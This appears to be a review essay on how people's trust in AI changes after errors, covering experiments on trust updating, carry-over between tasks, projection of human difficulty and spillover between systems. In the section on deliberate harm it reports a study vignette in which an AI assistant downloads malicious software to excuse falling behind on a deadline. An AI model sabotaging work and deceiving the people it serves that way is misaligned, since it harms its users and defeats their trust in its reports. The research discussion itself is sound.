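In the Beta-Binomial model, 13 right answers and one wrong one lead to the same belief in any order. Freel and colleagues tested whether people's trust follows this rule. Each participant played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. They each saw 14 images labelled by what looked like an AI classifier, which made one mistake or none. Every mistake was a false alarm about a harmless image, and a separate group of 117 people had rated how serious each one would be.

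A severe error on the last image reduced trust the most. Average trust was 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 after a mild error on the last image. In the military role, people who saw a severe error last rated their trust about 0.85 points lower than people who saw no errors, while those who saw a mild error last trusted the classifier as much as those who saw none. One participant commented: "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

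Some participants who saw an early error regained their trust. One, whose classifier got the first image wrong, said it went from a "bad AI tool" to a "surprisingly really good AI tool". After an early error, later successes can change the user's mind, while a final error is still fresh in memory when the researcher asks for a rating. The experiment did not test whether the effect of a late error would fade after a few more correct labels.

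Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors matter more when the stakes are high, because the differences between individual conditions were significant only in the military role. Their evidence is weak, because their overall analysis found no significant effect of the role, either by itself or in combination with severity and timing, and each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people. Trust after a severe last error was about 0.55 points lower in the social media role too, and the study was too small to tell whether that was chance.

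A lower rating after a severe error isn't necessarily irrational, because Freel and colleagues asked about trust, which also depends on how much harm an error could do.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confident but wrong answers from a system led to a loss of trust that lasted over many later interactions. If the system was overconfident on only one type of input, people lost trust in it for that type.

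A calculation with invented numbers shows why confident errors should affect trust more than less confident ones. Suppose a user thinks an assistant's stated confidence is either accurate or meaningless. If it is accurate, answers given with 95 per cent confidence are wrong 5 per cent of the time. If it is meaningless, answers are wrong 40 per cent of the time at any stated confidence. An error made with 95 per cent confidence is then eight times as likely if the confidence is meaningless, so it multiplies the odds that the confidence is meaningless by eight. A right answer given with the same confidence is only about 1.6 times as likely if the confidence is accurate, so the user would need about five of them to cancel one confident error, and about 23 to cancel five. An error made with 60 per cent confidence would not change the odds, because it is equally likely in both cases.

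### When algorithms are the usual choice

People may judge an algorithm's mistakes harshly because it is an algorithm, or because it is a newcomer doing a job that people normally do. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,199 people, that separated these explanations. In the first, participants read about a test of college admissions methods. Either a human officer or an algorithm had to pick out which 30 of 100 former students had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them.

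Some participants read that human officers were the conventional choice, and others read that algorithms were. The college had used the conventional method for ten years, about 85 per cent of colleges used it, and colleges depended on it to keep admissions running.

In the first experiment, when using a human was the convention, participants rated the algorithm's errors 0.78 points more serious than the human's on a six-point scale. The gap fell to 0.31 points when using an algorithm was the convention. In the second experiment, about faulty loudspeakers, the gap fell from 0.68 to 0.23 points. Participants in the first experiment also preferred to keep an algorithm that had made an error over a human who had made one when algorithms were the convention, but preferred to keep the human when humans were.

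The framing most changed which method people recommended for future use. When humans were presented as the conventional choice, 55 per cent recommended the human after the human erred, but only 11 per cent recommended the algorithm after the algorithm erred. When algorithms were presented as conventional, the figures were 18 per cent for the human and 19 per cent for the algorithm. Tariq and colleagues conclude that presenting algorithms as conventional completely offset algorithm aversion in these recommendations.

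That conclusion goes too far, because each of those comparisons is between a conventional method and an unconventional one. It is fairer to compare the human and the algorithm when they have the same status, and participants still favoured the human. As the conventional choice, the erring human kept the support of 55 per cent of participants and the erring algorithm 19 per cent. As the alternative, the human kept 18 per cent and the algorithm 11 per cent. Both had more support when they were the conventional choice.

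The benefit of being conventional may also be partly rational. Ten years of use and adoption by 85 per cent of colleges are evidence that a method works fairly well. In the Beta-Binomial model, this evidence counts as more past successes, so one bad test should change the belief less. Tariq and colleagues attribute the effect to a bias towards the status quo, but their design does not separate that bias from a reasonable inference about the method's record.

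Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion to answers attributed to AI. In the experiment, 349 people in the UK judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned 50 pence for each correct judgement. Some read that economists had written the answers, some read that AI chatbots had, and the rest received no information about the source. All three groups saw the same answers, two of which were wrong. Participants who read that chatbots had written the answers accepted about as many as those who read that economists had.

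This does not contradict the finding that people turn against algorithms after seeing them err. Antoniou's participants received no feedback while judging the answers, so they had no confirmed error to react to. The result fits the other experiments, in which people were at least as willing to trust an algorithm as a human until they had seen it perform. It also does not rule out some aversion to chatbots. For questions with clear mathematical answers, Antoniou's test ruled out only differences larger than 1.5 net votes (the answers a person accepts minus those they reject). Changing one verdict moves that score by two, so people could still have accepted chatbot answers 10 percentage points less often than human ones.

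### Large reactions and slow updating

In some of these experiments, people became much less willing to use an algorithm, yet Biswas and colleagues found that people adjust their beliefs at only about half the benchmark rate. These findings need not conflict, because the experiments measured different things and differ in almost every important respect.

| Experiment | Task | Evidence of errors | Comparison | Outcome |
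|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Forecasting | 10 or 15 forecasts with true results | Model or human | One choice for the whole bonus |
| Berger and colleagues | Forecasting | 8 forecasts with true results | Human or software advisor | Weight on advice |
| Freel and colleagues | Image labelling | One error in 14 images | Errors of different severity and timing | Trust rating |
| Biswas and colleagues | Grammar, travel, pictures | Right or wrong after each of 30 problems | Benchmark for updating | Estimated accuracy after each problem |
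| Tariq and colleagues | Admissions, quality control | Written report of a failed test | Human or algorithm, conventional or not | Seriousness and recommendation |
| Antoniou | Economics questions | No feedback | Human or AI label | Verdict on each answer |

The apparent conflict could arise solely from what the experiments measure. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is 80 per cent accurate, gives that belief the weight of ten observations, and thinks their own answers are 78 per cent accurate. After one error, the benchmark estimate of the assistant's accuracy falls to about 73 per cent. If the user lowers their estimate by only half as much, it falls to about 76 per cent, which is still below 78, so they switch to answering alone. This user would appear to abandon the system after a single mistake if an experiment recorded only the choice, but to update too little if it recorded only the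 belief.

This cannot explain all of the aversion Dietvorst and colleagues found, because some of their participants rejected a model they thought was better than them. But it does mean a sharp fall in use isn't good evidence of a sharp fall in belief.

The slow average also hides a lot of variation. When Biswas and colleagues reanalysed their data, they found that participants left their estimate of the AI's accuracy unchanged after 67 per cent of the 7,200 problems. Overall, people moved 0.49 points for every point in the benchmark, but when they changed their estimate at all, they moved 0.95 points. Leaving out every case in which someone did not react necessarily makes the reactions look stronger, so the higher figure does not show that people update almost perfectly when they pay attention.

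Rounding may account for some of the unchanged estimates. If a belief rests on 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, the benchmark estimate falls from 80 to only 76 per cent after an error and rises to 81 per cent after a success. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten would report 80 each time. But rounding probably doesn't explain all of the unchanged estimates. Participants who never changed their estimate in 30 problems finished about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for everyone else, although their feedback was just as surprising.

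People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they expected, and somewhat more likely to do so after a failure than after an equally surprising success. An unexpected error can therefore greatly change one person's belief, even though most errors cause no visible change.

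## How people generalise from one task to another

People ask the same AI assistant to correct their grammar, plan their holidays and explain their test results, and their experience with one task can change what they expect of the assistant on another. This effect, called carry-over, can lead them to trust the assistant too little or too much. A user who gets bad grammar advice may stop asking for travel plans that would have been good, while one who gets good grammar advice may trust travel plans that are bad.

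### Carry-over between grammar, travel and pictures

Biswas and colleagues designed their experiment to measure carry-over. Their 240 participants did the three tasks in random order, which gave 480 moves from one task to the next. The scripted assistant's accuracy was 30 per cent on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures.

People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher in the main statistical model, and about 4 points higher in a simpler one. At that rate, someone whose estimate falls by 20 points during the grammar task should start the travel task 6 to 9 points lower than they otherwise would. Judging by how closely choices followed beliefs in the experiment, this would change their behaviour only slightly, so that a person who would have let the AI answer half of the travel problems would instead let it answer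 about 46 or 47 per cent.

Participants don't seem to have had strong views about which tasks the AI would be good at. Among people who finished the previous task with the same estimate, average starting estimates for the three tasks were within 3 points of one another, although the AI's accuracy differed by up to 60 points between tasks.

### How much of the carry-over is cause and effect

The figure of 3 to 4 points is a correlation. Someone who thinks highly of AI in general tends to give high estimates both at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if the first task taught them nothing. The main model partly adjusts for this. But when Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, carry-over shrank to 0.4 points for every 10, which they could not distinguish from zero.

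That comparison probably understates the true carry-over between tasks. It uses only two moves per person, and someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high estimate will also tend to finish it high, then start the third task closer to their usual level.

The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because chance decided whether a participant came from an accurate task or an inaccurate one. For every 10 points of actual accuracy on the previous task, people started the next one 0.9 points higher. Someone who had just done the picture questions started about 5 points higher than someone who came to the same task from grammar, with a plausible range of 3 to 8 points. The experience carried over, but the effect was small given the 60-point difference in accuracy.

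Slow learning within each task may explain why the difference at the start of the next task was only 5 points. Suppose a participant starts out thinking the AI is 65 per cent accurate, and gives that belief the weight of ten observations. After ten problems, the Beta-Binomial benchmark estimate would be 77.5 per cent if the AI got nine right and 47.5 per cent if it got three right, a gap of 30 points. Participants updated at about half the benchmark rate, so their gap would be 15 points. If they carry 30 to 43 per cent of that into the next task, they will start it 4 to 7 points apart, close to the observed difference. The correlational figure of 30 to 43 per cent may therefore be about right, although this calculation depends on how firmly people held their first beliefs.

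An earlier experiment also suggests that errors themselves cause people to generalise from one task to another. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), some participants saw an AI make the best possible predictions on two tasks, while others saw an AI that made a systematic error on one of them. The error led people to trust the AI less, and rely on it less, on the other task as well.

Biswas and colleagues scripted the AI's answers to control its accuracy, which made their experiment differ from ordinary use. The grammar task was to judge whether a sentence was correct, so random guessing would have been right half the time, and the scripted AI did worse than that. Few people will use a real assistant that bad at grammar. Participants also learned the right answer to every problem, whereas real users miss many errors. Participants could only accept the AI's answer or do the problem themselves. They couldn't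 reword the request, ask for an explanation or correct part of a reply. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people carry beliefs about an AI from one task to another than of how much they do so with a real product.

### Which answers change which expectations

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied generalisation across many more tasks. They use the term "human generalisation function" for how a person who has seen a model's answer to one question judges how likely the same model is to answer another correctly.

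To measure this function, they asked people to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and covered subjects including law, chemistry and moral philosophy.

In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most estimates did not change. Vafa and colleagues then ran the survey in stages to find pairs that did change people's minds. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do so, and they took most of the next stage's pairs from those it ranked highest. In total they collected 18,972 examples. Because they favoured pairs that affect beliefs, the collection is a good guide to which answers people generalise from, but it would exaggerate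 how often they do so.

BERT predicted people's reactions fairly well. Vafa and colleagues tested it on 492 new pairs of questions, each judged by at least eight people. Given one pair that changed most people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT gave the first a higher score 81 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. A simple model given only whether the first answer was right scored 60 per cent, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69 per cent. The content of the questions therefore matters beyond which task they come from.

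Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's beliefs. Across random pairs of questions, BERT's average predicted chance of a change was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. BERT had learned from a sample with many changes, so the difference between these figures is more informative than the figures themselves. A wrong answer about chemistry was likely to affect what people expected on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy had little effect on their expectations in arithmetic.

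### Why a stronger model could do worse

A more capable model can lead people to use it for tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People might wrongly trust the stronger model with single-variable calculus, because a person who can do multivariable calculus can usually do both.

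Suppose a user has 30 questions, ten each of three kinds, one of which is arithmetic. The user sees that the weaker of two models can only do arithmetic, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets ten right answers. After seeing the stronger model solve multivariable calculus, the user gives it all 30 questions and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. The stronger model solves more problems, but the user is better off with the weaker one if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

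To see whether real models had this problem, Vafa and colleagues tested eight of them on 500 sampled pairs of questions and used BERT to predict what a person would believe about each. They scored each answer as:

*y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it would be right, and *α* is the weight on errors. The person relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α* ÷ (1 + *α*), so a higher *α* represents a more cautious user. That threshold is 50 per cent when *α* is 1, and 99 per cent when *α* is 99. GPT-4 had the best average score at the 50 per cent threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99 per cent threshold (0.379). The much smaller Alpaca had the best average score at 99 per cent (0.392).

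Vafa and colleagues conclude that people became overconfident in the larger models after seeing them answer well. In one case, Llama-2 70B, another large model of the time, correctly answered a question about income and saving. This raised people's expectations for a basic arithmetic problem, which the model then got wrong.

The ranking is weak evidence that cautious users would have been worse off with GPT-4. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is tiny for a test with 500 pairs. The scores are also scaled so that a model gains almost nothing at the 99 per cent threshold by making fewer errors. At that threshold, the score mostly measures how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. Their average belief on those questions was about 62 per cent for GPT-4 and 61 per cent for Alpaca. In a hypothetical case where GPT-4 was wrong on 20 questions in 100 and Alpaca on 60, people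 with those beliefs would have been misled far less often by GPT-4.

Companies have since replaced all eight models, so the ranking has little bearing on current products. The data on how people generalise should stay relevant for longer, although Vafa and colleagues expect the pattern to change as people learn more about what language models can do.

### Easy failures and hard successes

People also consider how hard a question is. In one example from Vafa and colleagues, BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would barely change people's expectations on a difficult chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested this idea directly in *Human Learning about AI*. They use "human projection" to mean the assumption that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI.

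When judging people, it makes sense to treat a wrong answer to an easy question as much stronger evidence of low ability than a wrong answer to a hard one. Suppose a strong student gets 98 per cent of easy questions and 70 per cent of hard ones right, and a weak student gets 80 and 30 per cent. The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to get an easy question wrong, but only 2.3 times as likely to get a hard one wrong. If an AI system's failures are unrelated to how hard people find the questions, both kinds of failure are equally strong evidence of low ability, and the same reasoning is misleading.

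In 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux tested the version of ChatGPT then available on 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It got 82 per cent right, and its success on each problem was unrelated to how many adults could solve it.

The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems. The average estimate was 80 per cent, which was almost exactly right. But people expected it to solve about 90 per cent of the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65 per cent of the hardest, which was too low.

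In the next stage, about 800 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and estimated again. Failures on easy problems lowered their estimates more than failures on hard ones. Based on the statistical model, estimates fell about 5 points further (plausible range 1 to 9) after ChatGPT failed a problem that 9 per cent of people get wrong than after it failed one that 77 per cent get wrong. The difference was about 11 points when people judged human test-takers, so they seem to only partly assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI.

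The effect was larger for successes. Beliefs rose about 13 points more after ChatGPT solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that some of this difference may have arisen because people were making predictions about a hard problem, and success on another hard problem seemed more relevant.

### Using AI for everything or nothing

Projection can also affect which tasks people hand over. In another experiment, participants faced 60 mathematics problems, half easy for people and half hard. For each problem, they chose whether a person or an AI would attempt it, then saw whether the one they chose had solved it. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. At the end, participants decided who would attempt ten more problems of each kind.

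Some participants dealt with an AI named "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and displayed its answers as if someone were typing them. Others dealt with what the instructions called a black box.

| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 | Share choosing it, "Morgan" | Share choosing it, black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| People for easy problems, AI for hard | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
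| People for everything, or AI for easy problems only | 10.1 or 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

The human-like presentation made people more likely to use the AI for everything, including the easy problems where it did worse than people. In this experiment, that mistake led to only 1.2 fewer right answers out of 20, while rejecting the AI completely would have led to 4.3 fewer.

The theory behind the experiment predicts more all-or-nothing use of AI than the results show. In the mathematical model, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI always ends up using it for everything or nothing, because seeing it outperform people on one kind of task convinces them that it is better at both kinds. If AI gradually improves, such people adopt it too late and then use it for too much. But most participants in both groups learned to divide the work, so full projection describes only a minority.

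The evidence that a plainer presentation improves choices is also limited. The percentages come from 117 people. In an earlier round with 309 people, the black box also reduced use of the AI for everything but did not make the best choice more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the later round.

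### A parenting chatbot that misunderstood

An error can seem strange because of how difficult the task was, or because the answer is irrelevant to the question. Dreyfuss and Raux studied irrelevant answers with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one asked.

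The researchers picked pairs of real conversations, from a set of about 2,200, in which two users had asked the same thing and both had received a useless answer. Parents had rated the answers in each pair as equally useless, but had found one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. For example, when two users asked which brand of car seat to buy, one answer explained where in the car to install the seat and the other discussed brands of baby food.

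In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents read three useful answers from a chatbot, followed by two useless ones. About half saw useless answers that were more reasonable, and the rest saw less reasonable ones. Both groups lost trust in the chatbot, but the loss was 75 per cent larger among those who saw the less reasonable answers, and the fall in their estimates of its accuracy was 80 per cent larger.

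Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Among people who had seen reasonable errors, 49 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 per cent of the second (about 6 people) used it. Because so few people used it, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

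Everyone was judging the same chatbot, so the larger loss of trust cannot reflect a real difference in quality. But participants had no way to know this, and strange errors might well be a sign of poor quality across chatbots in general. Dreyfuss and Raux show that Dewey's answers are mostly useful despite its strange errors, but one chatbot is not enough to show whether the same is true of others.

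Strange errors also have the advantage of being easy to notice. A parent who asks for a car seat recommendation will not mistake advice about baby food for an answer, but might accept a plausible recommendation for the wrong seat. If users lose more trust over strange errors than over plausible ones, they may prefer systems whose errors they are less likely to catch.

### When generalising is reasonable

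Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as a departure from rational behaviour. That standard is too strict. Users often don't know how good an assistant is overall, and bad work on one task may be a sign that they have a bad assistant. If accuracy varies by similar amounts on two tasks, A and B, a reasonable adjustment is:

change in expected accuracy on B = *r* × change in expected accuracy on A

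Here *r* is the correlation between accuracy on A and accuracy on B across the assistants the user might be dealing with. If *r* is 0.9, a 20-point fall in expected accuracy on grammar should lower expected accuracy on travel by 18 points. If *r* is 0.3, the same fall should lower it by 6 points, and if *r* is zero, it should have no effect.

By this standard, people who carry over 3 or 4 points in every 10 are acting as if *r* were 0.3 or 0.4, which is not an obviously foolish guess about real assistants. In the experiment, *r* was −0.5, because anyone who had just done the 30 per cent task, for example, had only the 60 and 90 per cent tasks left. The guess was therefore wrong there, but participants could not have known that. Dreyfuss and Raux say it is largely an open question whether one AI system can be ranked consistently above another across tasks.

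How well human difficulty predicts AI difficulty depends on the type of work. It did not help predict how well ChatGPT did at mathematics in 2023. In software, METR has found that models succeed less often on tasks that take skilled people longer, so someone who expects an agent to fail more often on a week-long task than on an hour-long one will usually be right.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error, because a user who knows little about a system has to base their expectations on something. Learning about each task separately would avoid false generalisations, but it is slow. For someone who uses an assistant for 50 kinds of task, checking ten answers in each would mean checking 500 answers. Generalising saves most of that work, at the risk of being wrong about some of the tasks.

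The likely cause of a failure can be a better guide to where else a system will fail than the subject or difficulty of the task. Court citations and journal references belong to different fields, but models probably invent both because neither follows a pattern. A lawyer who catches an assistant inventing a case has good reason to check its medical references for an injury claim. The invented case is much weaker evidence that the assistant will get a calculation wrong when it can test the result by running a program, even if the lawyer would find the calculation much harder than looking up a case.

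## How one system's failure affects trust in other systems

A lawyer who catches one company's assistant inventing a case may also come to distrust other companies' assistants. This effect of one system's failure on trust in another is called spillover. The other system may have a much better record, so people who generalise too freely could reject a product that would have served them well.

Early research on spillover used simpler machines than chatbots. In *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (2010), Keller and Rice gave people a simulated flight task in which automated aids helped them monitor several gauges. People treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated unreliable ones, a pattern known as system-wide trust. But the aids shared a cockpit, so people had a more obvious reason to see them as parts of one system than they would with two chatbots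 from rival companies.

### News of a benefits error

The best-known evidence on AI comes from *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people. The researchers preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting data.

In the first experiment, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who received home care from the state of Arkansas. The state recalculated her needs and cut her care from 56 hours a week to 32. In the real story an algorithm did the calculation, but some participants read a version in which a person did it. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm (or another person) working for Kentucky would get disability benefits wrong.

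The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a modest difference of 0.36 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant who judged the algorithm would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen participant who judged the person roughly 60 per cent of the time. Longoni and colleagues use "algorithmic transference" for this tendency to generalise failure from one algorithm to another more than from one person to another.

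They found the same pattern with other stories and other groups of people:

| Failure that participants read about | Participants | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care hours cut in Arkansas | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Welfare payments miscalculated in Britain | 300 people, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False accusations of benefit fraud in Michigan | 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
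| Most unemployment benefits wrong in Michigan | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Most family benefits wrong in Michigan | 201 parents and expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 |

The result for technology workers suggests that ignorance of computing is not the main reason people generalise from one system's failure to other systems. In the experiment on unemployment benefits, participants also took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and high scorers generalised from the algorithm's failure about as much as low scorers.

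The gap between algorithm and person was about half a point in the four experiments that used news stories, and between 0.55 and 1 point in the six where participants read that a review or audit had found most of the decisions wrong. The experiments differed in other ways too, but a larger gap makes sense when most of an algorithm's decisions are wrong, because its design is probably at fault and another algorithm could share the flaw.

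### What the experiments leave out

Everyone in these experiments read about a failure. Without a group that read about none, it is hard to tell how much of the gap the story caused and how much already existed. If people who had read nothing would have rated the Kentucky algorithm at 5.0 and the person at 4.5, for example, then the story raised both ratings by about a third of a point, and people generalized from the algorithm's failure no more than from the person's.

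The starting ratings could also have differed in the other direction. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen any forecasts expected the model to outperform them. If people expect the same of benefits algorithms, the gap understates how much one algorithm's failure affects trust in others.

In several of the later experiments, Longoni and colleagues tried to give all participants the same expectation of error by telling them that 35 to 40 per cent of benefits calculations are inaccurate. This only partly solves the problem, because the figure did not separate calculations by people from those by algorithms, so participants could still have thought that algorithms made more of the errors.

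The human versions of the stories were also rather strange. The British one had a single person calculating benefits for a whole country, as an algorithm can. A more natural comparison would be an office whose staff had all learned from the same manual. People might expect another office with that manual to make the same mistakes, which would narrow the gap between the human and algorithm versions.

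The experiments were also very different from everyday use of AI. Participants only read about unnamed government algorithms. Someone choosing between two chatbots can try both, and might quickly replace an assumption about the second with experience.

### Why people generalise more from algorithms

Longoni and colleagues think the reason is that people believe algorithms resemble one another more than humans do. Participants in the experiment on unemployment benefits rated how similar such algorithms, or such people, were to one another, with an average of 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. In the statistical model, this difference in perceived similarity accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap in expected failure.

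That analysis cannot establish the cause, because participants rated similarity after predicting whether the second algorithm would fail. Someone who had predicted a failure might have called the algorithms similar to justify the prediction. The researchers also measured whether people attributed the failure to internal or external causes, but those attributions did not explain the gap.

Another experiment, with 403 people, provides stronger evidence because it changed how similar people believed the algorithms were. Some participants read that different contractors train each state's algorithms, so the algorithms have very little in common.

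| What participants read about similarity | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Members of the group have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

Learning that the algorithms varied lowered the rating of the second algorithm by 0.64 points, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. This result also partly makes up for the missing no-failure group, because if people simply thought that all algorithms were bad at calculating benefits, learning that they differed should not have helped much. However, the message was very forceful, and some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected.

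The evidence is weaker for the deeper explanation, which comes from research on prejudice. People tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as all alike, and Longoni and colleagues argue that people treat algorithms as such a group. In a survey, 300 people rated how far an algorithm belonged to their own group at 1.86 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.34 for a human. But people would presumably give a dishwasher a low rating too. They may think two algorithms are more alike than two clerks for the same reason they think two dishwashers are more alike than two cooks, which has nothing to do with prejudice.

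In an experiment with 400 people, the gap was larger among those who were more uncomfortable with new technology. It was statistically significant only for people who scored above 3.17 on a five-point discomfort scale, on which the average score was 3.41.

### Human oversight and willingness to apply

Another experiment tested whether human oversight would limit how much one algorithm's failure reduces trust in another. The 304 participants read about a failure in Michigan and then rated how likely wrong calculations were under Ohio's plans. The rating was 5.39 when an algorithm had failed in Michigan and another algorithm would make the final decision in Ohio, and 4.60 when a person had failed and another person would decide. It was 4.30 when an algorithm had failed but a person would make the final decision in Ohio after an algorithm did the first calculation.

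Longoni and colleagues conclude that oversight eliminates transference. But participants may still have thought the second algorithm was just as likely to err, and expected the person to correct it. That expectation may be too optimistic, since the medical students in the experiment by Vicente and colleagues followed wrong advice about a third of the time on a task they could do almost perfectly alone.

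In three experiments, people who had read about a failure rated whether they would still apply for a service if they needed it, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). On average, those who had read about an algorithm's failure, and whose own state used an algorithm, said they were less likely to apply than those who had read about a person's failure and whose state used a person. The averages were 3.15 versus 2.63 for disability benefits, 3.97 versus 2.93 for family benefits, and 4.36 versus 3.56 for help from a consumer protection agency.

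News of a failure does not explain all of this reluctance. Expecting the second algorithm to fail accounted for only 24 to 30 per cent of the difference in each experiment. Much of the rest may come from people who would rather not have an algorithm decide their case, whatever they have read. The experiments did not include a group who had read about no failure, which would have shown how large that preference was.

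Another experiment, with 299 people, is more relevant to commercial products because it also tested spillover between brands. After a scandal over miscalculated benefits, participants rated the likelihood of a repeat at an average of 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. In the brand version, most participants assumed that people had made the decisions. A headline that blames a company may therefore do less damage to its rivals than one that blames "AI", though the experiment did not test a brand known for its AI.

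### Spillover from deliberate harm

The experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) concern deliberate harm, not error. Participants read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. One group read that the assistant downloaded malicious software so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. The comparison group read that it downloaded ordinary software to do its job.

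The first experiment, with 720 people, described either a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant. The second, with 684, described an assistant named Ezal as either human or artificial. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to behave immorally. They also rated chatbot or human assistants as a group in the first experiment, and AIs and humans in general in the second.

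| Experiment | Target of the rating | After ordinary act | After harmful act | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| First | Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| First | The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| First | Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Second | Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| Second | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
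| Second | Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| Second | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, the harm damaged the reputation of both kinds of assistant. The difference between the rises of 1.19 and 0.82 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the experiment is weak evidence that spillover is equal. In the second experiment, the AI's behaviour affected opinions of AIs in general, while the human's had almost no effect on opinions of humanity.

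Opinions of AIs changed more than opinions of humans, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard in which people judge AIs more harshly. But even after reading about the sabotage, people thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15), so the table doesn't show that people judged AIs more harshly overall.

The difference could also be reasonable. Most people have met or heard of thousands of people, including some very bad ones, but know of far fewer AI systems. One AI saboteur should therefore change their opinion of AIs more than one human saboteur changes their opinion of humans. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people don't yet have enough experience of AI to hold stable views about its morals. They also suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, but they did not test either explanation.

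The second experiment differed from the first in naming the assistant, using wider groups and asking each participant about both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have reduced the spillover between humans.

### Beliefs about learning

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In four experiments in different settings, people generalised AI errors more broadly than comparable human errors, seemingly because they believed AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

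The explanation fits what Berger and colleagues found about trust in a single system, where people gave much more weight to software that visibly improved. But it only partly accounts for spillover. A system that can't learn will probably repeat its own error, but that does not explain why a different system would make the same error. People would also have to believe that the two systems started with the same weakness, which returns to the idea that AI systems are alike.

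If perceived similarity drives spillover, a company could limit the damage from a rival's failure by showing that its own system works differently, but if beliefs about learning drive it, the company would do better to show that its system has improved. Longoni and colleagues tested the first approach, and it worked. Dai and colleagues varied only one factor in each experiment, so their evidence on beliefs about learning is probably correlational.

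A third project, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), set out to test whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people less willing to use unrelated ones. Its abstract describes a survey-based experiment with several tasks and proposes that spillover works by lowering people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. It reports no results. Biswas and colleagues cite the work as showing that the effect occurs, but their citation alone should not count as another demonstration of it.

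### Crises that reach other organisations

Spillover can also affect organisations that use AI. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, argue that a crisis spreads from one organisation to another only when people readily associate the two, perhaps because both are in the same industry, and see the crisis as a sign of a wider problem. They list five kinds of crisis that people tend to see this way: deceptive content, job losses, technical failures, data leaks and discrimination.

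One example is *Sports Illustrated*, which faced criticism in 2023 for publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names. Other publishers that used AI, such as BuzzFeed, then came under scrutiny. In another example, British universities using software to detect AI-written essays falsely accused some students, and doubts spread to universities that used different detection software.

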